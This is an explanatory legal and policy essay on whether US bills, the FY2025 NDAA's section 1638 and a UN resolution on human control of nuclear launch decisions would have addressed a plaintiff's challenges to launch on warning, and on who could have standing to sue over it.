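In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the policy in section 1638 to this shared position. The two governments did not sign a treaty, define human control or arrange any way to check each other's systems. An American court could not enforce the statement, but it may still have some diplomatic value, because a government that openly abandoned it would have to explain why.

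In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. It called for human control and oversight of those systems. Close to 120 states voted in favour, fewer than ten against, and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, voted against.

The Assembly can only recommend such measures to its members, so the resolution would not bind the United States even if it had voted in favour. The American vote also makes it harder to argue that the resolution reflects customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must. A private plaintiff would meet the same obstacle as the Marshall Islands, which could not get an American court to enforce a disarmament promise even in a treaty the United States had ratified.

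### Would any of these rules have covered Johnson's complaint?

The Senate's ban would not apply to a launch on warning in which people took part but had only minutes to act. A President who gave the order would have made the "decision to initiate the launch", however little time he had or however poor his information. The ban would apply to Johnson's case only if "essentially autonomous" meant that no person made the decision, and the declassified record does not support that.

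The 2023 bill would not have addressed Johnson's complaint, for a similar reason. A President who approved a launch from a prepared list of options would meet the bill's definition by controlling the targets and timing, even if the warning he acted on was completely false.

Section 1638 mostly covers what happens after a President has decided. Two officers who turned their keys on a mistaken order would have taken "positive human actions". *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. On that reading, Congress has accepted more automation in early warning, the part of the system that worried Johnson most.

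The section is more relevant to Johnson's third suit, over the crews' orders to launch on any message with valid codes, because it lists validating those messages as a safeguard. But his objection would have applied even if validation worked perfectly, since a false warning can lead to a genuine order.

A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would prohibit AI in "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", according to her office's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026). Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* describes the ban as applying to AI used "to execute" a launch. That could rule out AI in the equipment that handles a launch order after a President has given it, which the Senate committee's ban on AI decisions might allow. Neither wording clearly covers the software that warns of an attack.

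The 2022 posture review comes closer, because its promise to keep a person in the loop covers the information a President receives. But the duty officers of 1979 and 1980 were already in the loop in that sense. The Pentagon did not promise that the person would have enough time or independent evidence to disagree with a computer.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 would require more. Its list of high-consequence uses includes any use of AI "relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" (U.S. Senate, 2026), although the definition also depends on the Secretary of Defense designating the use. For such uses, the Pentagon would have to name human decision-makers with documented authority and the practical ability to override or stop the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026).

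Of the wording in these proposals, "practical ability" comes closest to Johnson's phrase "competent judgment". A court could ask whether someone with eight minutes and no evidence of his own could in practice override a warning. The Pentagon would answer that duty officers had done so within minutes, three times in seven months. Johnson would then have to show that a warning could pass every check those officers had.

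All the AI rules also fail to cover ordinary hardware faults. A faulty chip caused the false alerts of June 1980, and few people would call that AI. Coons and Reed use a broad statutory definition of AI, which covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That might include a program that compared infrared glows with earlier Soviet launches, but not a chip that turned zeros into 2s, even though the chip's errors could mislead a President just as badly.

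Some less prominent parts of the Senate proposals could have helped Johnson more than the launch ban. Coons and Reed's bill would require the Pentagon's test office to ensure that AI systems work as expected in "realistic operational environments". Martin Moore, the rocket-range programmer, had pointed out that nobody could fully test missile warning software that way. The bill's review process exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear how much of it would apply to a warning system. The Pentagon has also proposed cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

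The Senate committee would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Johnson had no such records, because NORAD did not count its computer faults before June 1980. Years of records might give a future plaintiff the probability that Johnson lacked. But the Pentagon would probably classify anything about nuclear warning, and then only Congress would see it.

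To fully cover Johnson's complaint, a law would have to restrict launch on warning itself, regardless of who made the decision or what kind of computer supplied the data. Congress could, for example, forbid launching ICBMs before a nuclear explosion has been confirmed. Johnson's second complaint used roughly that limit, but none of these measures includes it.

### Who could bring a case?

An ordinary citizen who sued under the Senate's proposed ban would have a much clearer legal rule to rely on than Johnson had, but would still have difficulty showing a concrete personal injury, the requirement that defeated Johnson. Congress could not remove that requirement just by letting anyone sue. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue over a violation, but the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that plaintiffs must still show an injury.

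A citizen can more easily sue for documents. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency's refusal to hand over requested records is enough of an injury to sue, so the citizen does not have to show that they are in danger. But the Act exempts properly classified information, which would include current launch procedures. Historians have obtained older war plans through declassification requests, but usually decades after the plans were in force.

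A court might turn away even a member of Congress, although Johnson argued that launch on warning took away Congress's power to declare war. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by six members who said that a law letting Presidents cancel items of spending had weakened their votes. The justices called that loss too abstract and too widely shared among legislators. They struck down the same law a year later, when New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers sued over money they stood to lose.

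Legislators have a better chance if Congress has acted as a body. In the 1990 suit over Iraq, Judge Harold Greene rejected the government's argument that courts could not decide what counts as a war, but he refused to order anything because a majority of Congress had not yet taken a position. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington let the House of Representatives sue over money the Trump administration had spent on a border wall against the House's wishes. The Supreme Court later had that ruling vacated as moot, so it is weak authority, but it suggests that the House might be able to sue if Congress refused money for an automated launch system and the Pentagon built one anyway.

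For most purposes Congress would not need a court, because it can hold secret hearings, refuse to fund a system and demand reports without having to prove standing. Coons and Reed's bill would require the Secretary to report to the defence committees every January until 2037. These powers depend on a majority wanting to use them and on the Pentagon telling Congress what it is building.

Johnson's third suit named launch crews as defendants, but a crew member might have made a better plaintiff, because a serving missile officer would have the most direct connection to a launch. In *Orlando v. Laird* (1971), the Second Circuit considered a challenge by soldiers with orders to go to Vietnam, and ruled against them because Congress had taken part in the war. The reservists in *Mottola*, who had no such orders, lost for lack of standing. Like the soldiers in *Orlando*, an officer on alert duty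 is already under orders, in this case to launch if a valid message arrives.

The officer would still need to show how those orders were causing harm. Captain Nathan Smith's injury was hard to identify when he sued President Obama, because he supported the campaign against Islamic State and was willing to fight in it. If the Air Force punished an officer for refusing launch duty, the injury would be much clearer. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for Minuteman duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane President. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

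An officer who loses a career has a concrete injury, but a lawsuit over it might not lead to a ruling on launch on warning. Judges usually expect service members to use the military's own appeals first and are reluctant to interfere with assignments and discipline. The government could also ask a court to exclude evidence of the launch procedures as state secrets. The officer would know more about those procedures than Johnson did, but could not lawfully reveal them to prove the case.

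A contractor can point to lost business, which courts readily accept as an injury. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal from military systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The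 court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). The appeals judges applied a procurement law and did not have to decide when the military may let a machine use lethal force.

A company that built missile warning software could bring a similar case if the Pentagon punished it for refusing to automate a step. But the case would be about the company's own treatment, and a court could restore its contract without considering whether launch on warning was constitutional. The company might also prefer to settle, since it could depend on the Pentagon for most of its income.
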